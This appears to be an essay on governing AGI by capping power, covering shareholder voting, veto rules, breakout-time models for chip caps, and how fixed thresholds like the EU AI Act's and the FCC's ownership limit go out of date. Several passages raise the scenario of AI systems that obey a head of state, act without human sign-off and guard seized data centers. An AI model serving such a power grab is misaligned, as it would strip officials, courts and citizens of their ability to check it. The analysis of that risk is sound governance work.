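In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading formal authority over AI companies as widely as he thinks is practical. Companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, would sell shares worldwide. Governments would regulate these companies and, ideally, promise not to seize them. Foreign states could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country.

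Some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, each top-class share has 1,000 votes, so the owner of one share in a thousand could outvote everyone else if the other shares had one vote each. He might reserve the classes with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some of the top class going to the founders. He says that votes should ideally be widely held as well. A 20% limit on shares would not achieve this by itself, and even a 20% limit on votes could leave one country deciding 97% of motions if the other holders were small and voted at random.

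Bostrom compares his model with a national project, which he considers the realistic alternative. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model. He also doubts that American democracy would keep control of a national project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, who was vice president, lacked the information he would have needed to object because he did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt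 died.

Forethought's note on world government objects to private AGI projects in general, and its argument applies to Bostrom's. A private AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Corporate governance was never designed to control political power and has never been tested on it. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI was working. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders, probably a small part of society, would be in charge. Forethought would rather have several democratic governments run the project together, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it.

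Forethought holds these views weakly, and it partly agrees with Bostrom. It considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its home government can monitor it and step in. Bostrom similarly expects the company and the government to check each other. Neither argument depends on how many votes each shareholder has.

Spreading votes widely could even increase the managers' real authority. Aghion and Tirole list having several superiors among the things that affect real authority. An investor with a thousandth of the shares gets a thousandth of the financial gain from checking the managers' decisions, so few small investors will bother. Many people also let fund managers vote for them. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares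 this to voters delegating power to elected representatives.

One of his technical suggestions would give formal rights more force. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the company's data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs. Unlike shareholders, who need managers to carry out what they vote for, the six countries would not need anyone else's cooperation. But the host government would have a strong incentive to disable this mechanism, so the other countries would have to be sure that it could not.

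### Counting decisions and refusals

Drafters could measure control by how often an actor gets its way instead of by votes. But this gives too much credit to the weak. If the six countries in the 1958 Council had voted at random, France would have been on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible results. Luxembourg, whose vote never mattered, would still have been on the winning side in 32. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting one:

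France: 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16

Luxembourg: 2 × 32/64 − 1 = 0

This correction works only if votes are random. In real decisions, an actor may get its way because it forced the result or because everyone wanted the same thing, and counting decisions does not show which.

Officials with AI advisers need a different test. Written procedures are a start, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes indicators for workplaces, such as whether workers can act on the AI's recommendations themselves, whether its output goes to the worker or the supervisor, and whether there is a procedure for disagreements. But people can follow a good procedure and still defer to the AI out of habit. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the system in practice, and that otherwise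 it risks becoming ceremonial. Giving the person explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

Auditors could slip deliberately bad recommendations in among the AI's real ones and count how many an official stops. If she catches 10 out of 100, her E in Aghion and Tirole's model is about 10% for errors of that kind. This is a better test than counting how often she rejects the AI's advice. A low rejection rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that she has stopped reading it, and an official who knows she is being watched could raise her rate by rejecting a few trivial recommendations each week. Auditors could plant bad recommendations in a benefits office, but probably not among a general's live orders.

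Vetoes may be the most useful part of formal authority to count. Suppose ten officials must all approve an order, and each would independently refuse an abusive one with probability 20%. The order gets through with probability:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Suppose a constitution requires ten people to sign an order, and all ten do whatever the same AI adviser recommends. If the adviser objects to an abusive order 20% of the time, the order gets through 80% of the time, because all ten signatures depend on one judgment.

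A rule based on vetoes would therefore need to set a minimum number of people who can stop a decision and who do not share a superior or an AI supplier. Such a rule would protect other people's power to refuse rather than limit the powerful actor's votes. Inspectors could check employment records and supply contracts, but they would again miss hidden loyalties. More vetoes would also slow down useful actions, including responses to an attack. And a veto protects people only when an action needs someone's approval, so the officials' vetoes would not stop a leader whose AI systems will act without the ten signatures.

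## How fast could a free resource become a capped one?

Every cap leaves some resource uncapped, and whoever holds that resource can get around the cap by conversion, such as spending cash on chips, or by substitution, such as using better algorithms instead of more chips. A leader whose AI systems act without anyone's approval can also use them to take other resources, such as chips, money or territory.

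Conversion adds to the capped quantity, so inspectors with a complete register will see it. Drafters can at least estimate how long conversion takes and ask whether other actors could respond in time. More thorough inspection won't catch substitution, because the count stays the same and nobody has hidden anything.

### Baldwin and Walzer on exchange

A resource is fungible if its owner can easily exchange it for something else or use it for another purpose. Baldwin suggests ranking power resources by how well they work in most situations and on most people. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would come near the top, and hula hoops near the bottom. But having more of a resource can sometimes do harm. For example, a state that stores food for a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse poor countries food aid.

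Baldwin therefore suggests assuming, as a working rule, that a resource is useful only in particular situations unless evidence shows otherwise. This is sensible for a scholar explaining why strong states lose, but it is riskier for the drafters of a permanent cap. If they wrongly assumed that a free resource could not become a capped one, they would leave a permanent gap.

AI also gives money more uses than it had in 1979. A rich person could not have hired a competent and obedient civil service at short notice then, but may soon be able to do so by renting AI labor.

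The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a theory of such exchanges in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He calls a good dominant if having it lets people get many other goods. Where money is dominant, the rich get better houses and also better schools, lighter sentences and public office. Walzer would let people hold unequal amounts of each good but stop them from using one good to get the others. He prefers this to having a government make everyone's holdings equal, because he thinks inequality would return as people traded. The government would then have to keep stepping in, and people would compete to control such a powerful government.

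Walzer calls the forbidden trades blocked exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of his chapter on money, lists many of them, including the sale of human beings, votes, officials' decisions, verdicts in criminal trials and exemptions from jury duty. An AI treaty in this spirit would let a company get as rich as it liked but limit how many chips its money could buy. The American rule on remote access to chips already works like this for Chinese companies, since it restricts what they can rent, however much they offer to pay.

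In an interview, *The Free Market and Morality*, Walzer says he would limit how much wealth people can have, in addition to blocking certain exchanges. He says money would be harmless if it could buy only rare books and fancy dinners. Limiting wealth as well makes sense if people can get around the blocks, as when a donor who may not buy a vote buys the advertising that wins it.

Waldron (1995) argues in *Money and Complex Equality* that Walzer is wrong to sort goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money, and that we should question what goods mean instead of taking those meanings as given. The objection has some force for AI, because no society has a settled view on whether one person may buy a million digital workers, whereas most agree that votes are not for sale. Drafters who wanted to block that purchase would have to argue from its danger rather than from custom.

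### The main routes

Construction takes up much of the time needed to add computing capacity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much notice a state should have to give before leaving an AI treaty. It cites Epoch AI estimates that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months.

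Nobody seems to have measured most of the other delays. Those marked with an asterisk in the table are judgments.

| Conversion | Route | Typical delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money into chips | Buy and install them | 3 to 6 months from sale to use, or 4 to 12 if the buyer needs a new site | Epoch AI's estimates |
| Money into rented compute | Sign a lease | Weeks to months* | SpaceXAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic |
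| Energy into compute | Power chips that the actor owns or can buy | 4 to 12 months for a new site | The same construction times |
| Compute into AI labor | Stop training and run copies of an existing model | Days* | The chips and the model are already in place |
| AI labor into better algorithms | Assign agents to research | Months* | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 |
| AI labor into cyber force | Assign agents to find and exploit flaws | Unknown | Tests of models, which leave out how states use them |
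| Money into political influence | Fund campaigns and lobbying | One election campaign* | $333 million spent against California's wealth tax, with unknown effect |
| Authority into anything | Seize it | Days, if people obey* | The American steel mills in 1952 |

Energy is the weakest starting point for acquiring a capped resource, because a power station can't compute anything without chips. Renting is the fastest lawful way to get compute, since the chips are already running. Several routes can also be combined. A company with cash and a trained model could lease a data center and have a large AI workforce soon after the contract began, so a cap on AI labor gives little warning if money is uncapped.

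Seizure can be faster than any purchase. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government took control that night, and the companies' managers kept running the mills. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful, and Truman gave the mills back. This was a blocked exchange that worked, because a president's authority did not extend to private factories and everyone involved accepted the court's decision. If a president seized data centers, and AI systems loyal to that president ran and guarded them, a similar ruling might have no effect.

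### Breakout time in nuclear diplomacy

The idea of breakout time comes from efforts to limit Iran's nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines it as the time a country would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb, usually taken to be 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. According to Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, the fear is a fait accompli before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it.

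Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months. It had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and reaching 20% takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, 90%. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and to a 300 kg stockpile, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. Together these limits raised the breakout time to about 12 months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the negotiators wanted to make breakout slower and less attractive, but did not expect to make it impossible.

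Breakout time has known weaknesses. It doesn't measure a country's intentions. By June 2020 Iran had exceeded the limits and its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, yet the US State Department judged that it was not working on a weapon. Breakout time also covers only the production of material for a bomb, and former American officials thought that building the bomb itself would take about another year. The most serious problem may be what the Arms Control Association calls a "sneak-out". American intelligence agencies thought that Iran, if it decided to build weapons, would more likely do so at secret sites, where nobody would be tracking its progress.

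These weaknesses carry over to AI. A company that goes from 19% to 21% of the world's chips has broken a 20% cap but hasn't taken over anything, so other actors would still have some time to respond. If the company holds unregistered chips, those actors may already have lost months. The Iranian deal also kept its legal limits well short of a bomb's worth of material, a margin that a cap set exactly at the dangerous level would lack.

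### A model of a breakout in chips

A simple model, with numbers chosen for convenience, illustrates how quickly an actor could use money to exceed a cap on chips.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows at a rate g a year and chips wear out at a rate d. Buyers must replace the worn-out chips and also add the growth, so each year they buy a fraction g + d of the stock. An actor starts with a share s₀ of the stock and from then on makes a share u of all purchases. Its holdings rise with its purchases and fall as its own chips wear out, which gives:

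yearly change in share s = (g + d) × (u − s)

The actor's share therefore moves toward u, quickly at first and then more slowly. The time it takes to pass a cap c is:

t = ln((u − s₀) ÷ (u − c)) ÷ (g + d)

The formula applies only if u is greater than c. An actor that starts below the cap and makes at most 20% of purchases never holds more than 20% of the stock.

If d is 0.2 and g is 1.0, an actor that has 10% of the world's chips and starts making 40% of all purchases passes a 20% cap in 0.405 ÷ 1.2 years, or about 4 months. If g is 0.03, it takes 0.405 ÷ 0.23 years, or about 21 months. Because growth compounds continuously in the model, a g of 1.0 means the stock multiplies by 2.7 each year, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI recently measured for rated compute. A g of 0.03 is typical of a mature industry.

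Fast growth makes a cap easier to exceed because past holdings count for less. With g at 1.0, chips that exist today will make up only 30% of those in service a year from now, so this year's buyers will own most of the stock. With g at 0.03, today's chips will make up 79%, so most of next year's stock already has an owner.

Drafters could try to copy the Iranian deal by setting the legal limit far enough below 20% to give a year's warning. With g at 0.03, a legal limit of about 15% would be enough. With g at 1.0, no limit would be low enough, since even an actor starting with no chips would reach 20% in seven months. Drafters could then get a year's warning only by restricting purchases. If the actor with 10% of the chips were limited to about 24% of purchases, it would need 12 months to pass the cap.

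Faster growth would also bring an actor's share back down sooner. If suppliers stopped selling to an actor that had reached 30%, its share would fall back to 20% in about 4 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one, without anyone confiscating chips. This would require the suppliers to cooperate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling a pause in AI development. In the model, a follower that broke the agreement would need less time to catch up with the leader as compute grows, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to that time. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two such closely matched parties could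 not start an agreement at the model's baseline cost of monitoring, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

### Chip supply and power connections

An actor might not be able to make 40% of the world's chip purchases. Google, the largest owner, has about 25% of all the chips sold so far, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory means that a newcomer would have to outbid companies with orders already in place. If the actor made only 25% of purchases, it would take 11 months to pass the cap instead of four. If a shortage stopped the world's stock from growing and the actor still made 40% of purchases, it would take 24 months. But a state that took control of the chip factories could raise u to 100% and pass the 20% cap in about five weeks.

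Buildings and power connections add more delay. If a cap counted only running chips, the four to 12 months of construction would come on top of the model's four, for a total of eight to 16. An actor that planned ahead could avoid most of this, because a cap on chips would allow it to put up empty buildings and install turbines and cooling towers, then buy the chips last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises a similar worry that developers who expect a fixed-term treaty to lapse could spend its final months preparing to speed up. Inspectors could treat a large empty data center as a warning sign.

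The model does not account for renting. An actor that leases a tenth of the world's running chips raises its share of use by ten percentage points on the day the leases begin, however slowly the world's stock is growing. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the leases before they took effect.

Rules built into the chips would help more than construction delays. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states have signed them. A state that left the agreement could not simply switch its existing chips to forbidden work. It would have to make unrestricted chips, which would give other states a chance to react, and no state now has a complete domestic supply chain for advanced chips. In the model, an actor that could not use its old chips would start again from zero, so breakout would take seven months instead of four, even if it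 could somehow buy 40% of the world's output in unrestricted chips.

### When factories build factories

Robots, on average, don't share the unusually fast growth of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately. Their supply currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what is made now, though Epoch expects suppliers to raise the limit.

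Some researchers expect this to change once robots can build more robots and the factories that make them, a process they call an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In 2026 Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy with free labor could grow. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he estimates that it could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

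These are estimates of what is physically and economically possible. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the analysis shows an industrial explosion could happen but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The weekly figure in particular would need technology that doesn't exist.

The table applies the share model to each growth rate and keeps the other assumptions at 40% of purchases, a 20% cap and d = 0.2.

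| Growth of the world's stock | g | From 10% to 20% | From nothing to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 months | 42 months |
| Mature industry | 0.03 | 21 months | 36 months |
| Doubling every three years, like robot production today | 0.23 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Doubling every year, as Binder estimates | 0.69 | 5 months | 9 months |
| AI chips today | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Doubling every week | 36 | 4 days | 7 days |

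The supply of AI chips is already growing faster than Binder's automated economy would. An industrial explosion would make the rest of industry grow roughly as fast as AI chips do now, so there would be just as little warning before caps on weapons, robots or factories were needed.

An actor whose robots mine the ore, make the parts and build the next factory does not need to buy much from anyone, so inspectors who watch purchases could miss its growth. Suppose it has 10% of the world's industry and everyone else's stays the same size. If its industry doubles every year, its share passes 20% after about 1.2 doublings, or 14 months. If everyone's industry grows at the same rate, its share never changes, so the danger comes from one actor growing faster than the rest. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined this way. Walzer's remedy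 of blocking exchanges would not stop it, because that works only where somebody trades.

### Which free resource does the most damage?

For now, wealth is the uncapped resource that could become a capped one fastest. Compute turns into AI labor quickly, but an actor at its compute cap has no more chips to run the extra workers on. AI labor can produce better algorithms and cyberattacks, which are mostly substitutes for chips. Money buys chips, electricity, rented compute, finished AI labor, drone parts and some political influence. A cap on any of these will be under pressure from every rich actor below the limit, and their purchases will look like ordinary business until one puts the buyer over the cap.

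Some individuals could afford a large share of the world's AI chips. A tenth of all those sold by the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents. If they drew as much power per H100-equivalent as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, they would need about 1.7 GW. At Epoch's estimate of $26 billion a gigawatt, the servers and networks would cost roughly $44 billion. Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta was worth nearly five times as much in January 2026, although he could not have sold it all at that price.

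Formal authority can reach further than wealth, because a government can seize wealth. But seizing a company or a data center still requires police, managers and judges to cooperate. If AI systems took over those jobs and obeyed the head of state, authority would become the more dangerous resource to leave uncapped, and a cap on wealth would not protect against it.

Drafters who cannot cap wealth could still block its most dangerous use, which is buying compute. If no actor may make more than 20% of the world's chip purchases or lease enough chips to exceed 20% of the running total, then no actor can spend its way past a 20% cap on compute. The limit would also have to cover buying companies that already own chips.

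## How would a permanent measure go out of date?

Any cap, including a limit on purchases, has to state an amount, and a permanent cap needs one that still makes sense decades later. The amount can become outdated because the world total grows or because technology changes what a given amount can do.

### The same cap after twenty years

Suppose drafters limit each actor to 10% of the world total of some resource, and the total then grows by 30% a year. After 20 years it will be about 190 times as large:

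1.3²⁰ ≈ 190

Once the world total has grown about 190-fold, an actor at an absolute ceiling set at 10% of the total on the day of signing will hold about 0.05% of the total. Under a 10% share cap, the actor may hold 19 times as much as the whole world holds today.

Where growth is faster, as in AI computing, the two kinds of cap diverge within a few years:

| Growth of the world total | Absolute ceiling after five years, as a share of the total | A 10% share after five years, compared with today's whole world |
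|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, as in a mature industry | 8.6% | 0.12 times |
| 30% a year | 2.7% | 0.37 times |
| 2.6-fold a year, as for rated AI compute recently | 0.08% | 12 times |

An absolute ceiling protects people whose ability to resist doesn't grow. If 10,000 armed drones could subdue a town today, the same number could probably still subdue it in 20 years, unless the town had bought better defenses. A share cap mainly protects the large actors from one another, as it would with compute. Even if everyone obeyed a 10% limit, the townspeople would live alongside at least ten actors that could each own more drones than the whole world has now.

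An absolute ceiling on every state would eventually stop growth. If all of the roughly 200 states held the maximum, they would together hold 20 times today's total, which the world would reach in about 11 years at 30% growth. Beyond that, companies and individuals would have to own the rest, or states would have to break the cap. The largest states would want to abandon the cap much sooner.

Some people want a ceiling this tight. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting advanced AI, suggests that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. It argues that a limit set too low would prevent a few people from pursuing some interesting projects, while a limit set too high could kill everyone. The site also concedes that AI won't always need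 enormous amounts of computing power. Its prices imply that eight H100s cost at least $240,000. If computing per dollar improves 1.36-fold a year, as in Fogelson and colleagues' illustration, the same computing power will cost about $10,000 in ten years, and inspectors will have to police hobbyists.

### Who counts the total?

A share cap avoids these problems, but somebody has to count the world total. An actor with 2.2 million H100-equivalents has 11% of a world total of 20 million but only 9.6% of 23 million. The capped actor therefore wants inspectors to find as many chips as possible elsewhere. Its rivals want the opposite, since a rival that hides chips lowers its own count and raises everyone else's measured share.

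Inspectors also have to count every actor's chips at the same time. If the world's stock triples in a year, a six-month-old total is too low by a factor of 1.73. An actor with 10% of today's chips would then appear to have 17%.

An actor's share can also rise when it has gained nothing. If an actor holds 8% and a war or a crash destroys half of what everyone else has, its share rises to 15%. Drafters could exempt increases that come from others' losses, but then an actor could sabotage its rivals' data centers and keep the larger share.

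### Training-compute thresholds

Laws on AI already contain fixed technical numbers. The best-known are thresholds for how many operations a developer used to train a model, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues trace their early history in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer may exceed these thresholds if it accepts extra duties, so they are not caps, but they show how quickly a fixed number can go out of date.

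The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The threshold covered the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶, roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, because it was aimed at models that nobody had yet built. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which became law in 2025.

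The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, 16 months after Biden's order. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030.

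These counts are rough, because many developers don't publish their training compute. When Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure which side of California's threshold that model is on. Most estimates also cover only the main training run, whereas the European total includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. According to Pistillo and colleagues, many later improvements to a finished model help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some help as much as an increase of more than 20-fold.

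How should regulators update a threshold like this? The answer depends on what they want it to catch. In Epoch AI's data the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise at that rate. A threshold meant to catch every model as capable as GPT-4 has to fall as algorithms improve. If it falls by two thirds a year, the two aims lead to very different numbers after three years:

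Only the most advanced models: 10²⁵ × 4.6³ ≈ 10²⁷

Every model as capable as GPT-4: 10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²³

A regulator told only to keep the threshold up to date could justify raising or lowering it. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold. A law meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons would favor lowering it, since a dangerous model remains dangerous after a more capable one appears.

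Aarne and Petrie argue that international rules can safely follow the frontier because the actors with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This argument is reasonable when the threat is terrorists with old models, but much weaker for a cap on power, which exists because people may not be able to trust the actors with the most compute.

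A threshold defined as a share of the largest training run's compute could update automatically. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 has 235 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only 11 trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. However, the leading developer could raise the threshold for everyone by training a larger model.

For now, people have to update the thresholds. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology is due to recommend changes every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The two federal rules that used 10²⁶ ended before they needed updating. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Diffusion Rule, which applied the number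 to exports of models, ended in November 2026.

Keep the Future Human proposes turning such numbers into hard limits, starting at 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. Both would be "adjustable as appropriate". According to the essay, the limits would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and might need tightening as algorithms improve. Their effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on who adjusted them.

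### The limit on television reach

For over twenty years, no American company could own television stations that together reached more than 39% of the country's households. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had limited national ownership in some form since 1941, according to Mondaq's *FCC Moves To Eliminate National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026).

The FCC's limit on the share of households a television company can reach included a conversion factor that went out of date. Stations on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels used to have weaker signals than stations on lower channels, so in 1985 the FCC decided to count only half the households in a UHF station's market. UHF stations lost that disadvantage when American television went digital in 2009, but the discount remained. The FCC abolished it in 2016 and restored it in 2017, after a change of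 administration. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households and still comply with a 39% limit. Any cap on compute would need similar conversion factors, such as the rate Epoch AI uses to convert chips that can't handle 8-bit numbers.

Viewers were also moving to streaming services, but the limit counted only broadcasters. The FCC gave this as a main reason for repealing the limit in August 2026, by two votes to one. It had already waived the limit to let Nexstar buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. Common Dreams' *Coalition Files Emergency Motion to Stop Trump FCC From Unleashing Media Consolidation* reports that, according to the advocacy group Free Press, the merger gives Nexstar access to 80% of households.

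Whether the FCC had the power to do this is still in dispute. In 2004 Congress told the agency to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39%. The FCC (2026) argues that the power to modify rules includes the power to modify them again, and cites a court's remark that an earlier figure of 35% was only a starting point. The conservative group CPAC replies that Congress took the limit out of the agency's periodic reviews so that it would be mandatory, according to *CPAC Files Amicus to Block Nexstar Merger* (2026) from Newsmax, which is itself fighting the merger in court. TV Technology's *FCC to Vote on Replacing National Broadcast Ownership Cap* reports that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, also says only Congress can raise or remove the limit.

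The FCC's repeal of its national TV ownership cap takes effect on January 11, 2027, unless a court stops it. In November a coalition of unions and nonprofit groups asked a federal appeals court to block it, according to TV Technology's *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. If the repeal stands, the FCC will judge each merger on whether it serves the public interest. Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026) explains that opponents will be expected to show harm from the particular deal. Under the old rule, the buyer had to justify an exception.

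### The limit on bank deposits

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 bars a bank from buying a bank in another state if the two would together hold more than 10% of American deposits. Regulators can easily check the total because insured banks regularly report their deposits to them. But a bank may grow past 10% by attracting customers, and it may buy a failing bank even when over the limit. JPMorgan Chase already had more than 10% when it bought the failed First Republic in 2023.

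The rule works fairly well for banks because it never forces them to turn depositors away, and a merger gives regulators an obvious time to check. It would work badly for AI because AI companies grow mostly by adding chips. A 10% limit of this kind would stop Google from buying CoreWeave, but Google could still add as much computing power as CoreWeave has, 850,000 H100-equivalents, to its own data centers.

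The deposit limit appears to be still in force, although regulators are loosening other parts of merger review. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to let more small deals through automatically unless it asks for further information within 21 days. The agency would have trouble abolishing the 10% limit as the FCC abolished its own, because Congress wrote the 10% into the statute as a condition that regulators must apply, but set the television figure by telling the FCC to change its own rules.

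### Who may revise the measure?

A measure that nobody can change will go out of date, as the UHF discount did. But whoever can change it decides who is over the limit, so every actor near the limit has a reason to win them over. A cap set as a share of the total reduces the problem, since nobody has to raise the number as the world grows, but it gives power to whoever counts the total.

Regular reviews are the usual way to keep a measure up to date, but they would have to be frequent. The FCC reviews its other ownership rules every four years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a limit on training operations becomes 81 times looser in that time, compared with three times looser in one year and about 1.3 times looser in three months. Regulators can also be slow. The FCC took nine years to decide what to do about the national television limit.

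A review can also be limited to weakening a cap. The law behind the four-yearly reviews requires the FCC to repeal or modify any rule that no longer serves the public interest. After a court ruling in July 2025, the agency's chief of staff concluded that "we can't tighten" the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urged to Repeal Remaining Broadcast Ownership Rules* (2025).

### Expiring rules and vetoes

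The most detailed proposal for updating a rule is Aarne and Petrie's, for their security processors. In its basic form, a small group of major states must all sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, and chips that haven't received a new one lock down.

Expiry makes people act, but it also gives any one state leverage over the rest, because it can refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the current version. A state could then cheat by agreeing to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centers. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that report which version they are running, and signing devices that number every signature so that nobody can issue two conflicting ones.

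For a cap on power, the veto is the most worrying part of this design. Aarne and Petrie admit that if all must agree, the state most willing to take risks decides. Under a cap, the strongest actor could also veto any new measure that would bind it. The United States, for example, would have little reason to approve a measure that exposed its lead in AI compute if the existing one didn't.

The alternative is a supermajority. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it alone, and drafters could give every state fewer. Aarne and Petrie warn that the other states could then act together against one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mostly by that state. They add that the power to overrule a single state might help prevent concentrated power. Major states would probably demand enough votes to protect themselves, though they might accept fewer if they couldn't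 tell which of them would be outvoted.

Drafters could let a simple majority tighten the cap but require a large supermajority to loosen it. If neither side had the votes, the existing number would stay in force. Bribing or threatening a few members would then not be enough to loosen the cap, although a majority could still tighten it to target a rival.

### A cap that can only get tighter

A stronger version of this idea would forbid loosening altogether. Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite ratchet, in which rules can only become more permissive. It protects chip owners from abusive new restrictions, but nobody can add a restriction when evidence of a new danger appears. A ratchet toward stricter rules would let regulators respond to new dangers, but they could never undo a mistaken or abusive restriction.

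A rule against loosening the cap would also be a poor match for an absolute ceiling, which already gets tighter relative to the world total every year. "Tighter" also has no clear meaning when the unit changes. Suppose regulators replaced a limit of one million H100-equivalents with a limit of 1,000 MW. An actor whose only data center was Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW, would go from over the cap to under it. An actor that had only Amazon's New Carlisle site, with 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 MW, would go from under to over. Because the change would loosen the cap for one actor and tighten it for the other, a rule against loosening could block every change of unit, including the ones a permanent cap would need most.

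Aarne and Petrie consider more general limits on future rules, such as a ban on changes that favor particular states. They think these limits would be very hard to write precisely enough for a chip to enforce. A court could apply a vaguer standard, but then the judges would hold some of the power to revise the rules.

### Purpose in the text, number in an annex

The last remedy is to state the cap's purpose in the main text, which is hard to amend, and put the number and unit in an annex that is easier to change. The European AI Act works roughly this way. It describes the kind of model it is meant to cover, and the Commission can adjust the threshold. A stated purpose also lets a court judge whether a revision serves it. A treaty meant to stop any actor from overpowering the others would support a share cap, while one meant to protect people without AI would support an absolute ceiling.

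The FCC removed its numerical limit but says it still wants local programming, competition and a variety of viewpoints, which it now intends to pursue case by case. A similar body could drop a cap on compute while claiming to serve the cap's purpose better. To prevent this, the main text would have to require that some numerical limit always be in force, keep the old number until a new one replaced it, and let others besides the reviser challenge the change before it took effect. In the Nexstar case, the companies announced that they had closed the deal minutes after the FCC approved it.

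## Is it better to cap several quantities than one?

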